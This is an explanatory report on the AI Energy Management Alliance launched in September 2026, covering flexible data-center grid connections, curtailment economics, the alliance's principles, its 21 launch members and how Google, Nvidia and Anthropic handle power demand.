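# Who Joined the AI Energy Management Alliance at Its Launch in September 2026

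## What is the AI Energy Management Alliance, and what do its members want?

The AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA) is a US trade group that wants data centers to get grid connections sooner if they can cut their electricity use when power is short. Its founding members, Google, Nvidia (a chip designer) and Emerald AI (a startup whose software adjusts how much power a data center draws), launched it on 16 September 2026. Another 18 organisations joined as launch partners, including the AI developer Anthropic and the electricity company National Grid, according to the launch announcement cited in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026). The executive director is Frank Lacey, an energy industry executive.

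The members want grid connections for flexible data centers that come sooner, or carry more power, than the usual rules allow. In return, the owners would promise to draw less from the grid on request during hours when the system is short of capacity, which the industry calls curtailment. A flexible data center can do this by delaying or moving computing, using batteries or running its own generation. Harder (2026) adds in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, a report for Axios, that such a facility might also avoid the cost of some grid upgrades.

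The alliance has to persuade regulators, utilities and regional grid operators. A utility delivers electricity to customers over its own wires, usually at regulated prices. A regional grid operator, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest or ERCOT in Texas, runs the transmission system and the power market across many utilities. The alliance also has to win over the public. Harder cites a poll in which 84% of Americans said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices, and Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's founder and chief executive, told her he wants communities to see the facilities as "good grid citizens".

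### Why peak demand sets the size of a grid

A power system has to meet demand at every moment, so its owners size it for peak demand, the highest level it must meet. Demand peaks in a small number of hours a year, such as on a hot afternoon when many air conditioners are running or on a very cold morning. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the peaks planners prepare for come less than once a year on average. The rest of the time, many of the power plants and wires have capacity to spare.

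Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A grid that averages 6,000 megawatts (MW) and peaks at 10,000 MW has a load factor of 60%. *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) puts average use of the US grid at only 50%. Sivaram has software to sell, but people with no stake in the alliance describe the problem similarly. In Heatmap's *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026), Abraham Silverman, a former general counsel of New Jersey's utility regulator, says the hottest or coldest day of the year forces the building of a new transmission line, which everyone then pays for. Fortune (2026) quotes Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power producer Constellation Energy, one of the launch partners, as saying, "We don't have a supply problem; we have a peak problem."

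The cost of serving new demand therefore depends on when it occurs. Extra sales in off-peak hours spread the fixed cost of the grid over more electricity, which can hold prices down, while extra demand at the peak requires building more grid.

### Why a new data center can wait years

A large customer or a power plant must go through interconnection before it can draw or deliver power. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to join the grid. Grid operators have traditionally taken requests in order of arrival. According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), they test each request by taking the most power that the lines and substations can carry without overheating, subtracting the capacity already allocated to others, and comparing the remainder with the newcomer's maximum at the annual peak.

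That test assumes the data center will be running at full power when the grid is under the most strain. Planners typically treat data centers as "firm" loads, meaning that the grid must guarantee them full power at all times, even in rare emergencies. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes this practice to a lack of data on how flexible large computing loads can be. A data center can therefore fail the test even if the grid could fully supply it in all but a few dozen hours a year.

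After a failed test, the grid has to be upgraded, which may require new transformers and circuit breakers or heavier wire on existing transmission lines. This equipment is scarce. Norris and colleagues report that by mid-2024 a transformer took two to five years to arrive, up from less than one year in 2020, and that in late 2023 the lead time for high-voltage circuit breakers had reached 151 weeks. Some utilities reported connection delays of up to 7 to 10 years, and Sivaram now writes of waits of "a decade or more". These figures are at the long end of the range, and many projects will wait less.

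For a non-firm connection, the planner assumes that the data center will cut its demand in the critical hours, and so may find that some of the upgrades can wait or are unnecessary. The customer can also agree to curtailment only until the utility finishes the upgrades, and then get firm service.

This idea predates the alliance. Utilities have long sold "interruptible" service. In March 2022, ERCOT set up an interim process for large customers who wanted to connect within two years, and proposed to study some of them as flexible. Federal rules have for years given power plants a similar choice. A generator can connect faster and more cheaply if it gives up payments for guaranteed capacity and accepts a higher risk of curtailment. The alliance wants this kind of arrangement to become a regular way for data centers across the country to connect.

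### How a data center can cut its demand

Broadly, the operator can do less computing for a while, or can keep computing and get the electricity from somewhere other than the grid.

To do less computing, a data center can use software to pause a job, postpone it to the evening, send it to a data center in another region, or cap the power of the chips so that the job runs more slowly. Some jobs tolerate this much better than others. A weeks-long training run can lose three hours without much harm, but someone asking a chatbot a question expects an immediate answer. Operators can also coordinate their cooling systems to save some power.

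The other approach is to discharge batteries or start generators on the site, which lowers demand on the grid while the computing carries on. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) note in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* that equipment which runs for only a few hours a year produces very expensive electricity. They add that on-site plant may just move the new capacity from the utility's side of the meter to the customer's, and that it draws on the same strained supply chains that made flexibility attractive in the first place. Sivaram similarly complains that data centers that leave the grid altogether compete with it for turbines and transformers. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of any flexible data center that relies on its own turbines.

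### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a grid can supply 10,000 MW. Its existing customers use 9,900 MW for 40 hours of the year and at most 9,500 MW for the other 8,720. A developer wants to add a 500 MW data center.

| | The 40 peak hours | The other 8,720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Existing demand | 9,900 MW | up to 9,500 MW |
| With a data center that always draws 500 MW | 10,400 MW | up to 10,000 MW |
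| With a data center that drops to 100 MW at the peak | 10,000 MW | up to 10,000 MW |

If the data center runs constantly, the grid is 400 MW short for 40 hours a year, and somebody must provide 400 MW of new capacity that sits idle the rest of the time. The grid needs no new capacity if the data center drops to 100 MW during those hours. Doing so cuts its consumption by 16,000 megawatt-hours (400 MW for 40 hours), about 0.4% of the 4,380,000 megawatt-hours it would use in a year of running constantly at 500 MW.

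That small percentage is central to the alliance's case, and similar reasoning underlies its claim that the existing US grid has room for about 100 gigawatts (GW) of flexible data centers. It is also a bit misleading. The data center in the example gives up 0.4% of its energy over the year, but it has to cut its demand by 80% during the hours when it curtails. Johnson and colleagues make the same objection to yearly percentages in general, noting that curtailing 0.25% of a facility's annual energy could mean one complete outage of 22 hours, or 175 hours at seven-eighths of its normal level. An operator would need quite different equipment for the two.

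Their own model divides the country into 16 regions and adds data centers without adding any power plants. With 50 GW of new demand, the new data centers had to cut less than 0.1% of their yearly energy use. But in 14 of the 16 regions, they had to cut more than 90% of their demand in at least one hour. By comparison, an operating AI data center cut its demand by 25% for three hours in a demonstration.

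Norris and colleagues, using a simpler method, had estimated milder cuts, with at least half of the new load able to keep running in nearly 90% of the curtailment hours. Most of the hours were also mild in the newer model. At 50 GW, curtailment averaged 16 hours a year, and only about four of those hours required cuts deeper than half. But the operator has to equip the site for the worst hour or else switch off.

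Location matters too, though the example treats the grid as a single pool. Johnson and colleagues got their low figures by placing data centers in the regions with the most room, but developers also consider land, water and fiber-optic lines. Announced projects would add about 13 GW of data center demand by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, while the model would have put less than 4 GW there.

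### The four principles

Nvidia published the alliance's principles on launch day, in a post by Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*. In plain words they are:

1. **Settle the obligations before the facility connects.** A data center should know in advance when it must curtail and what it must do in a contingency, such as the sudden loss of a power plant or a line. It should also know its duties on ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance instead of dropping off suddenly. When hundreds of megawatts of demand vanish in an instant, the grid has too much power, and a small fault can become a larger one.
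2. **Use the same technical requirements, measurements and data everywhere.** At present a developer may face different demands from each utility. In June 2026 both sides were still looking for common operating guidelines, according to Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*.
3. **Give a faster route to customers whose promises are credible and verifiable.** The post calls these routes "risk-adjusted" without spelling out the adjustment; presumably a facility that poses less risk to the grid would face a shorter process.
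4. **Share out connection costs according to what a facility really does to the grid.** The calculation should include benefits, such as upgrades that the utility no longer has to build, as well as burdens.

The third principle is the risky part of the trade. If a utility connects a data center because it promised to cut demand, and it fails to do so on the hottest day of the year, other customers bear the shortage. Sivaram acknowledges this, and told Harder that a facility should get a faster or larger connection only if its ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable". The fourth principle is more about money than speed, because a flexible data center that has spared the utility an upgrade would expect a smaller bill.

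Parker also describes the alliance as "technology-neutral" and "performance-based". Technology-neutral means that the rules should not favor one way of cutting demand over another: a battery, a gas turbine and a paused training run all count if they take the same load off the grid. Performance-based means that the grid operator should judge a facility by measurable results, such as how fast it responds, how long it can keep going, how predictable it is and how it behaves in an emergency. A rule on these lines might require a cut of 200 MW within ten minutes, held for four hours, and leave the method to the owner. (Those figures are also invented.)

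Neutrality makes it easier for companies that sell rival solutions to belong to the same group. It also means the principles don't address emissions, so a data center that met its obligation with diesel generators would comply just as fully as one that used batteries.

### The older alliance with the same initials

Harder reports that the alliance is technically a relaunch of an earlier AEMA, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, though Parker calls it "first-of-its-kind". The earlier group started in 2014 to represent companies that work in demand response, which means paying or requiring customers to use less electricity when the grid is under stress. Sivaram told reporters that it had become largely inactive by 2026.

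The older group launched in early February 2014, according to pv magazine's *Demand response alliance launched* (2014). Its founders included the aggregators EnerNOC and Comverge, which combined many customers' ability to cut demand and sold it to utilities or power markets. Johnson Controls, IPKeys and Landis+Gyr joined them, as did Walmart, which represented the customers. Jon Wellinghoff, the recently retired head of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the wholesale power markets, became its strategic counsel. Katherine Hamilton, who ran a policy consultancy, was executive director.

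It aimed to open more markets to demand response and get customers paid for it. Greentech Media expected the group to lobby, but Hamilton said it would not. She said it would work on education and on advocacy before regulators and grid operators, and Utility Dive corrected its story to include her statement. The opposition came from power plant owners, who earn less when customers cut peak demand. Wellinghoff said at the time that they wanted to protect their economic interests.

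Membership widened over the following years. *Energy Price Formation Demand Response Elements* (Advanced Energy Management Alliance, 2019), the group's slides for a PJM meeting, lists the aluminum maker Alcoa, the aggregators CPower and Enel X, the thermostat makers ecobee and Nest, and NRG, a company that owns power plants. A year later, *PJM DRS on Capacity Market MOPR Order* (Colbert, 2020) listed "Nest/Google" as a member. So two companies in the 2026 launch, NRG and Google, had already belonged to the older group, Google through its thermostats. The older group was still sending comments to Ontario's grid operator in September 2020 (Advanced Energy Management Alliance, *Energy Payments for Economic Activation of Demand Response Resources*, 2020), but its activity must have faded later.

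The executive director in 2026 is probably the same Frank Lacey who was vice chair of the board in 2014, when he was in charge of regulatory policy at Comverge. Neither Stan nor Heatmap makes the connection, but the name, field and organization all match. In 2014 Lacey told Greentech Media that the group would deal with "just demand response" and leave side issues alone. Sivaram described a similarly narrow focus for the new alliance in 2026, telling reporters it was "laser focused on flexible AI data centers".

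The older Advanced Energy Management Alliance represented factories, shops and households that already had a grid connection, and it wanted them to earn money by using less electricity. The AI Energy Management Alliance mainly represents data centers that are still waiting to connect and want an earlier place on the grid in return for cutting their demand. Its launch partners include power producers, whose resistance the 2014 founders had organized to overcome. Producers can still sell electricity to a data center for 8,720 hours a year if it cuts its demand for the other 40.

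## Who joined at launch, and why do reports count 18, 20 or 21 members?

Twenty-one organizations belonged to the alliance on launch day: 3 founding members and 18 launch partners. The names below come from Stan's report of the launch announcement. The type listed for each organization is the one that best fits its main business.

| Organization | Role | Type | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald AI | Founding member | Software | Adjusts how much power a data center draws |
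| Google | Founding member | Data center operator | Builds and runs data centers, and develops AI models |
| Nvidia | Founding member | Chips | Designs processors for AI |
| Analog Devices | Launch partner | Chips | Makes chips that measure signals and manage power |
| Anthropic | Launch partner | AI developer | Develops the Claude models |
| Verrus | Launch partner | Data center developer | Plans data centers with flexible power use built in |
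| National Grid | Launch partner | Utility | Delivers electricity in New York and Massachusetts, and owns transmission lines in England and Wales |
| AES | Launch partner | Power producer | Owns power plants, and also utilities in Indiana and Ohio |
| Constellation | Launch partner | Power producer | Owns the largest group of nuclear plants in the US |
| NRG | Launch partner | Power producer | Owns power plants and sells electricity to homes and businesses |
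| RWE | Launch partner | Power producer | German company with wind, solar and battery projects in the US |
| Camus | Launch partner | Software | Helps utilities manage their local grids |
| Encoord | Launch partner | Software | Simulates energy networks for planners |
| GridUnity | Launch partner | Software | Helps utilities and grid operators process interconnection requests |
| Splight | Launch partner | Software | Helps existing power lines carry more |
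| Voltus | Launch partner | Aggregator | Combines many customers' batteries and demand cuts and sells the capacity |
| Calibrant Energy | Launch partner | On-site energy | Provides batteries and other equipment at customers' sites |
| Fluence | Launch partner | Batteries | Supplies large battery systems |
| Generate Capital | Launch partner | Investor | Finances and owns energy projects |
| ClearPath | Launch partner | Policy nonprofit | Promotes clean energy policy, mainly to conservatives |
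| PassKey | Launch partner | Unclassified | Launch coverage gives only the name |

### Founding members and launch partners

The founding members launched the alliance, and the launch partners are the organizations that joined in time to be named in the announcement. Parker distinguishes the two roles, writing that the founding members "will be joined by launch partners from across the ecosystem". A launch partner is still a member in the ordinary sense. Heatmap counts Anthropic, NRG and Constellation among the members, and Sivaram uses "member companies" for a group that includes Anthropic and National Grid.

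Harder cites one person from each founding member: Sivaram; Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability; and Tyler Norris, Google's head of advanced energy market innovation. She quotes nobody from a launch partner. Norris was lead author on *Rethinking Load Growth* before moving to Google, so one of the best-known researchers behind the case for flexible data centers now works for a founding member.

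Two of the founders, Nvidia and Emerald AI, also have a financial tie. Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, took part in a $25 million funding round that Emerald AI completed in March 2026, Fortune reported at the time. The round brought the startup's total funding to $68 million.

It's less clear what the titles mean inside the alliance. Parker attaches no separate votes, fees or duties to them. Founders of a trade group often have more say over its policy than later members, and that may be true here, but this is a guess.

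Some coverage blurs the distinction between founders and launch partners. The headline of The News International's *Google, Nvidia, Anthropic bet on smarter grids for AI's power crunch* (2026) lists Anthropic alongside two of the founders, and the subheading describes four companies as forming the coalition. The article itself is more accurate, crediting Emerald AI with founding the alliance alongside Google and Nvidia. Anthropic is probably the best-known launch partner, which would explain why headline writers use its name.

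"Founding" refers only to the 2026 launch, because the older Advanced Energy Management Alliance had its own founders. Alcoa, Enel X and ecobee belonged to that alliance in 2019 but are not among the 21 members of the relaunched one.

### Where the other totals come from

Only Stan's total is supported by a complete list. The article reports that "Anthropic, National Grid and 16 others" joined as launch partners, and it names all 18. Adding the three founders gives 21, which is the best-supported total. Neither Sivaram nor Harder explains how they reached a different number, so the explanations of their counts below are inferences.

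Sivaram writes that Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia are founding the alliance, "which launches with 18 member companies". This more likely means that 18 others are joining the three founders than that there are 18 members in all, though Fortune's summary of the article shortens it to "18 members". The announcement that came out the same day also has 18 launch partners, and the four examples Sivaram gives (Anthropic, National Grid, AES and NRG) are all among them. If the 18 included the founders, there would be room for only 15 partners, and three of the organizations that Stan names would be left out.

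Even on the second reading, "companies" is slightly off. ClearPath is a nonprofit, so the launch partners are 17 companies and one policy organization.

Harder's figure is harder to account for. She writes that the coalition brings together "20 companies and organizations", one fewer than Stan's list. At least three explanations fit the arithmetic:

- **A late addition.** Harder's story appeared at 5 a.m. Eastern time on launch day, four hours before Nvidia published Parker's post, and drew on a call with reporters two days earlier. If one partner joined after the alliance briefed reporters, a count of 20 would have been right when she received it.
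- **ClearPath.** The alliance has exactly 20 companies if one leaves out the nonprofit. Harder's wording counts against this, because "companies and organizations" seems chosen to cover a member that is not a company.
- **Emerald AI.** Somebody may have added Google and Nvidia to the 18 partners and treated Emerald AI as the organizer.

The late addition seems the most plausible of these explanations, but only because the timing allows it. Axios corrected a polling figure in its story but did not change its count of 20 members.

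A more widespread error is to call every member a founder. Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026), a commentary published in October, describes all 18 members as founders. It also says that Google, Nvidia and Anthropic joined 15 other companies, which puts at least two of the real founders among the 18 and would leave room for at most 16 launch partners. Sivaram's sentence is easy to misread this way because "founding" and "18 member companies" are only a few words apart, but Nexithon Technologies may have picked up the error elsewhere.

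Other reports give no exact count. *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back* (Lilly, 2026) mentions "over a dozen launch partners", which is true of 18. Parker gives no number and names no partner, but points readers to "membership opportunities" on the alliance's website. The total of 21 therefore applies to 16 September 2026, and a later, larger count would not necessarily contradict it.

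Readers could mistake an earlier list of companies for the alliance's launch members. In March 2026, Nvidia and Emerald AI said they were working with six energy companies on AI data centers that support the grid: AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra (NVIDIA, 2026). Parker links to that announcement when describing the founders' existing work. Only AES and Constellation appear on both lists. The March collaboration was separate from the alliance, and taking part in it did not make the other four companies members.

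### Members that are hard to classify

Harder groups AES with National Grid as a utility, while Sivaram groups it with NRG as a power producer. Both labels are correct, because AES owns power plants and also delivers electricity over its own wires in two states. The table lists it as a power producer because that is closer to its business with the founders. Fortune's reporter had already put AES among the leading US power producers in March, when the company agreed to work with Nvidia and Emerald AI on powering AI data centers. Using Harder's label would move one member from the power producers to the utilities.

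Despite its name, National Grid is a utility in the US, not a regional grid operator like PJM or ERCOT. It has to follow the rules of the regional operators in New York and New England.

The table lists Google as a data center operator because the alliance's proposals would apply to its data centers, though Google also develops AI models and designs its own AI chips. According to Harder, Google has signed agreements with utilities across the country to cut up to 1 GW of demand when the utilities need it. Anthropic also needs large amounts of computing power, but its main business is developing AI models.

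Nvidia and Analog Devices share a label but are not close competitors. Nvidia's processors do the computing in AI data centers and account for much of the electricity used there. Analog Devices makes smaller components for power supplies, sensors and many other kinds of equipment. Lilly groups Analog Devices with Anthropic as "semiconductor and AI developers", separately from the electricity companies.

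Voltus is close to being a software company, but it sells capacity. *'Electricity is now the constraint'* (Dina, 2026) describes it as a virtual power plant, meaning many small resources that one company controls as if they were a single plant. Voltus draws on homes and batteries, and sells to the grid and to large electricity users. That makes it an aggregator, the type of company that dominated the older alliance in 2014. It is the only launch partner whose main business is aggregation.

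### Which types dominate

| Type | Founding members | Launch partners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Power producers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Data center operators and developers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Batteries and on-site energy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AI developers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Utilities | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Aggregators | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Investors | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy nonprofits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
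| Unclassified | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **3** | **18** | **21** |

Software companies are the largest group, with five members, followed by power producers with four. Classifying AES as a utility would not change that order.

If the members are grouped broadly, the largest group is the nine suppliers whose products or services help a data center become flexible or help a utility connect it (the five software companies, Voltus, Calibrant Energy, Fluence and Generate Capital). Many of them are far less familiar than the companies in the headlines. Five other members are in AI and computing (Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, Analog Devices and Verrus), and five are electricity companies (National Grid and the four power producers). The other two are ClearPath and PassKey.

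This is hard to tell from most of the coverage. When Harder, Sivaram, Heatmap and Lilly give examples of launch partners, they choose from the same seven: Anthropic, Analog Devices, National Grid, AES, RWE, Constellation and NRG. Stan also names those seven first, then lists 11 organizations as "the other launch partners", eight of which are suppliers. Someone who saw only the examples would think the agreement was between AI companies and electricity companies, and would miss the firms that hope to sell to both.

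Some of the selling has already begun. Dina names Google as one of the large users that buy capacity from Voltus. In November Calibrant Energy (2026) announced a $145 million debt facility for projects that include battery storage for a very large data center customer in PJM's territory. The headline does not name the customer. Some alliance members were already doing business with one another, as Nvidia and Emerald AI were with AES and Constellation.

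A headcount is a poor measure of influence because it gives Splight the same weight as Nvidia. Two of the three founders are among the largest companies in the world, and a regulator is likely to pay more attention to Google's promise to cut 1 GW than to the number of software firms on the list.

Parker also describes a broader membership than the roster shows. He writes in the post that the alliance "convenes the full value chain", and he names seven kinds of participant, from AI platforms to utilities and regional grid operators. No regional grid operator joined at launch, but the 21 members include at least one of every other kind. "Convenes" may mean only that the alliance intends to bring the operators into its discussions, and Harder lists them among the bodies it plans to lobby.

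## What role do the companies that build, run or rent AI computers play?

Google, Nvidia, Anthropic and Verrus all want the grid to take on more AI computers, but some have much more control than others over how much power those computers use. Google owns data centers and decides which jobs run in them and when. Nvidia makes the chips that its customers would have to slow down. Anthropic controls its own computing jobs but runs them mostly in buildings that other companies own and operate. Verrus develops data centers. If a utility needs 200 MW less on a hot afternoon, it can arrange that with Google alone, but at a site that Anthropic uses, the owner, the operator and the tenant might all have to agree beforehand.

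### Google

Google owns and operates its data centers and is a major user of them, so it can cut some of their demand without asking anyone else. It started by postponing non-urgent computing tasks when the grid was under strain. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* gives processing a YouTube video as an example. Google has done this in Belgium, with Centrica Energy and the transmission operator Elia, and in Taiwan, with Taiwan Power Company. Total consumption over the day hardly changes, but less of it falls in the hours when the grid is strained.

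AI came later. In 2024 Google reduced the demand of its machine learning jobs during three grid events with the Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska. It then signed agreements aimed at the same kind of work with two larger utilities, which the property news site Bisnow called an early test case for the big technology companies. By March 2026 there were five, according to Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*:

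| Utility | Main territory | Agreement announced |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | Indiana and Michigan | 2025 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Tennessee and parts of neighboring states | 2025 |
| Entergy Arkansas | Arkansas | By March 2026 |
| Minnesota Power | Northern Minnesota | By March 2026 |
| DTE Energy | Southeastern Michigan | By March 2026 |

Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, writes that the company can "limit or shift" some of its machine learning work. He doesn't specify whether that means training new models, running existing ones or both. None of the five utilities was a member of the alliance at launch. Google negotiated with each of them separately, which is slow, and part of the alliance's case for common rules is that they would avoid the need to do this every time.

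The agreements total 1 GW, which is a maximum. Kearney, who covered the contracts for Reuters, writes that Google is making "up to" 1 GW available for curtailment. The utilities may never have called on all of it. Harder reports that Google has "committed" this amount, and Sivaram writes that Google "runs" a demand-response portfolio of about that size. These verbs are less careful than Kearney's wording and could give the impression that Google regularly takes a gigawatt off the grid.

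Some of that gigawatt may not exist yet. Terrell presents the three newer contracts as a way for new data centers to connect sooner, and a data center still under construction has no demand to cut.

There is much less public evidence of actual cuts. Google has described the three Omaha events without giving the megawatts or the hours, and Terrell reports no event under the five contracts. He also doesn't say how often or for how long a utility may ask Google to cut its power use, or what Google owes if it cuts too little. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the contracts meet Sivaram's test that flexibility should be "verifiable and enforceable", though the utilities can. At least one utility seems satisfied. Steve Baker, president of Indiana Michigan Power, said that Google's flexibility at its new Fort Wayne data center would be "a highly valuable tool" in serving the site.

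Google mainly gains time. Idle chips are expensive, and they sit idle all the time while a data center waits for a grid connection. Suppose a contract made a data center shut down completely for 40 hours every year, which is probably harsher than anything Google has signed. Connecting one month earlier would give the data center about 730 extra hours of operation, enough to make up for 18 years of those shutdowns.

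Google says its demand response is limited because Search, Maps and cloud customers in fields such as healthcare need high reliability. Terrell writes that it will be available only at certain locations. Google is also limited by renting computing to other companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion. Google can postpone its own video processing whenever it likes, but it would presumably need a contract clause to pause Anthropic's work.

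Tyler Norris, who gave reporters the 1 GW figure, is Google's head of advanced energy market innovation, a title that suggests he works more on the rules than on the machines. Terrell describes that side of Google's work as helping states, regulators and utilities update power planning. One route is DCFlex, an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) program that Google helped found. As a researcher, Norris used a model to argue for flexible data centers, and he can now also cite signed contracts.

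### Nvidia

Nvidia sells processors to the companies that run data centers and has comparatively little electricity demand of its own to cut. It can instead offer the grid better controls on other companies' machines.

The most basic control is a power limit. An operator can set one on an Nvidia data center processor through software. The chip monitors its own power draw, and when it reaches the limit it lowers its clock frequency (the number of steps it takes each second) and usually its voltage too. The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly

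P = C × V² × f

where V is the voltage, f is the frequency and C depends on the chip and the job. If voltage and frequency both fall by 10%, this part of the power falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73% of what it was. The operator saves 27% of the power and the chip works 10% more slowly.

Real savings are usually smaller than this because the voltage cannot drop below a certain level, chips leak some power whatever they are doing, and the memory, network equipment and cooling also need electricity. But a job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory may hardly slow down.

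A large data center has tens of thousands of these chips running jobs of different urgency. In Nvidia's joint projects with Emerald AI, the startup's software selects which jobs to slow down. Nvidia supplies a reference design, a detailed plan for a data center that other companies can copy. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA and Emerald AI collaborate with U.S. energy firms* identifies it as the Vera Rubin DSX design and mentions a companion program, DSX Flex, that links the computing to grid services. Under the plan Nvidia announced with six energy companies in March 2026, on-site generators and batteries would power a data center until its grid connection is ready. After that, the same equipment could presumably carry part of the load whenever the grid is short of power.

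The first full-size test is Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Virginia. Emerald AI (2025) announced it with Nvidia, EPRI, the data center company Digital Realty and PJM. Sivaram wrote in September 2026 that it would start up later that year. The partners also want a certification standard for flexible data centers. A utility that trusted the certificate might not need to examine every site from scratch, which would serve the alliance's second principle, on common technical requirements.

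The evidence from before Aurora comes from smaller trials, of which Sivaram counts six by Emerald AI and Nvidia. The one in Phoenix combined Emerald AI's technology with Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud, on a cluster managed with Databricks software, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*.

Nvidia has a clear interest in the alliance's work, since customers who can't get power for more chips have little reason to order them. Parker calls power "a defining constraint" on the growth of AI infrastructure in the US. Nvidia takes the 100 GW estimate from a Duke University study, apparently the one Norris led, and values that much data center capacity at over $2 trillion of investment. That is more than $20 billion per gigawatt, and much of the money spent on an AI data center goes on chips.

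As Nvidia describes that estimate, the data centers would cut their demand by 25% for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year. Power limits could achieve much of that, but not the cuts of more than 90% that Johnson and colleagues found in the worst hour in most regions. For cuts that deep, an operator has to stop jobs altogether or use batteries and generators. Nvidia bears little of the cost either way, because the customer has usually paid for the chips before having to slow them down.

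Google's AI chips compete with Nvidia's for some customers, including Anthropic. Faster grid connections would help both companies sell more computing, so they can agree on grid rules while still competing over what to install behind the meter.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic is the only AI developer among the launch partners. It does not seem to have explained publicly why it joined, but its other statements make the decision unsurprising. In a 2025 policy report, Anthropic recommended support for utilities on interconnection reform, with an option to require connections for projects critical to national security. In its stock market filing of 2 November 2026, it warned that access to power can limit data center expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026).

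The most specific of its statements dates from February 2026, seven months before the launch. In Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, the company undertook to do the following:

- **Grid upgrades.** Pay for 100% of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly electricity charges. This includes the share that other customers would otherwise have paid.
- **Electricity prices.** Work to bring new power generation online to match its data centers' needs. Until that happens, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how far its demand has raised prices, and cover the difference.
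- **Curtailment.** Invest in systems that cut its data centers' power use at times of peak demand, and in tools that help the grid carry more.

Anthropic's promise on grid upgrades is the firmest, because a utility can calculate the cost of a substation. The price promise is harder to check because many things move electricity prices at once, and the amount owed depends on an estimate that Anthropic would help produce. On curtailment, the company says it is investing in systems but gives no megawatts, hours, sites or dates. Google, by comparison, has signed contracts for 1 GW.

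Anthropic has since repeated part of this to investors in its IPO filing, which mentions the public commitment to cover price increases, including the cost of grid infrastructure (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A company has legal reasons to be careful about what it says in such a filing, but mentioning a promise there doesn't give a utility or its customers a contract to enforce.

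These promises also give Anthropic a financial reason to want the alliance's rules. If it has to pay for every upgrade its data centers need, it saves money whenever a utility decides that a flexible site needs fewer upgrades.

### Whose data centers Anthropic uses

Anthropic's February promises apply "directly" only where it works with partners to develop data centers for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, the company is only "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices.

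Much of the computing comes from cloud companies. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, according to Sean. Anthropic's IPO filing also lists deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon has also built a campus for Anthropic, Project Rainier, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported would eventually reach 2.3 GW.

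Anthropic is also moving toward dedicated sites, under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini describes this as essentially "standing up its own data centers", but Anthropic's partners find the real estate, secure the power and manage the facilities, and Anthropic leases what it needs. One partner is the data center company Fluidstack (2025), which announced a $50 billion deal in November 2025 to build sites for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Another is Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) set up in August 2026 with Anthropic and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The investors own Theseus, which will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic.

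| Arrangement | Who runs the data center | Do the February promises apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in existing data centers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX | The supplier | No, Anthropic is "exploring" what to do |
| Amazon's Project Rainier campus | Amazon | Unclear, since Amazon owns it but built it for Anthropic |
| Anthropic Direct sites | Partners such as Fluidstack | Yes, where Anthropic helps to develop the site |
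| Theseus Infrastructure sites | Theseus | Presumably yes |

The first dedicated facility started operating in 2026. It may be the one in Barker, New York, on the site of a former coal plant, where Fluidstack leases the buildings. *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, part of the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, estimates the site's computing equipment at 42 MW in August 2026, rising to 378 MW in early 2027. Epoch AI considers it likely that Anthropic is the user.

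That is small compared with the company's total contracts. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic had contracted 15 GW of computing by October 2026, of which between 5.9 and 9.6 GW belonged to specific sites. For the remaining capacity, at least 5.4 GW, it's not yet possible to say who might cut demand or which utility would receive the cut.

A utility normally makes its agreement with whoever holds the grid connection, which at all of these sites is probably the owner or operator. That company could keep a promise to cut its grid use by switching to batteries or generators, and Anthropic might not notice. To do so by running fewer jobs, the company would need Anthropic's cooperation, because Anthropic knows which jobs can stop. Anthropic can pause its own work at any of these sites, but this helps the utility only if somebody has arranged it in advance.

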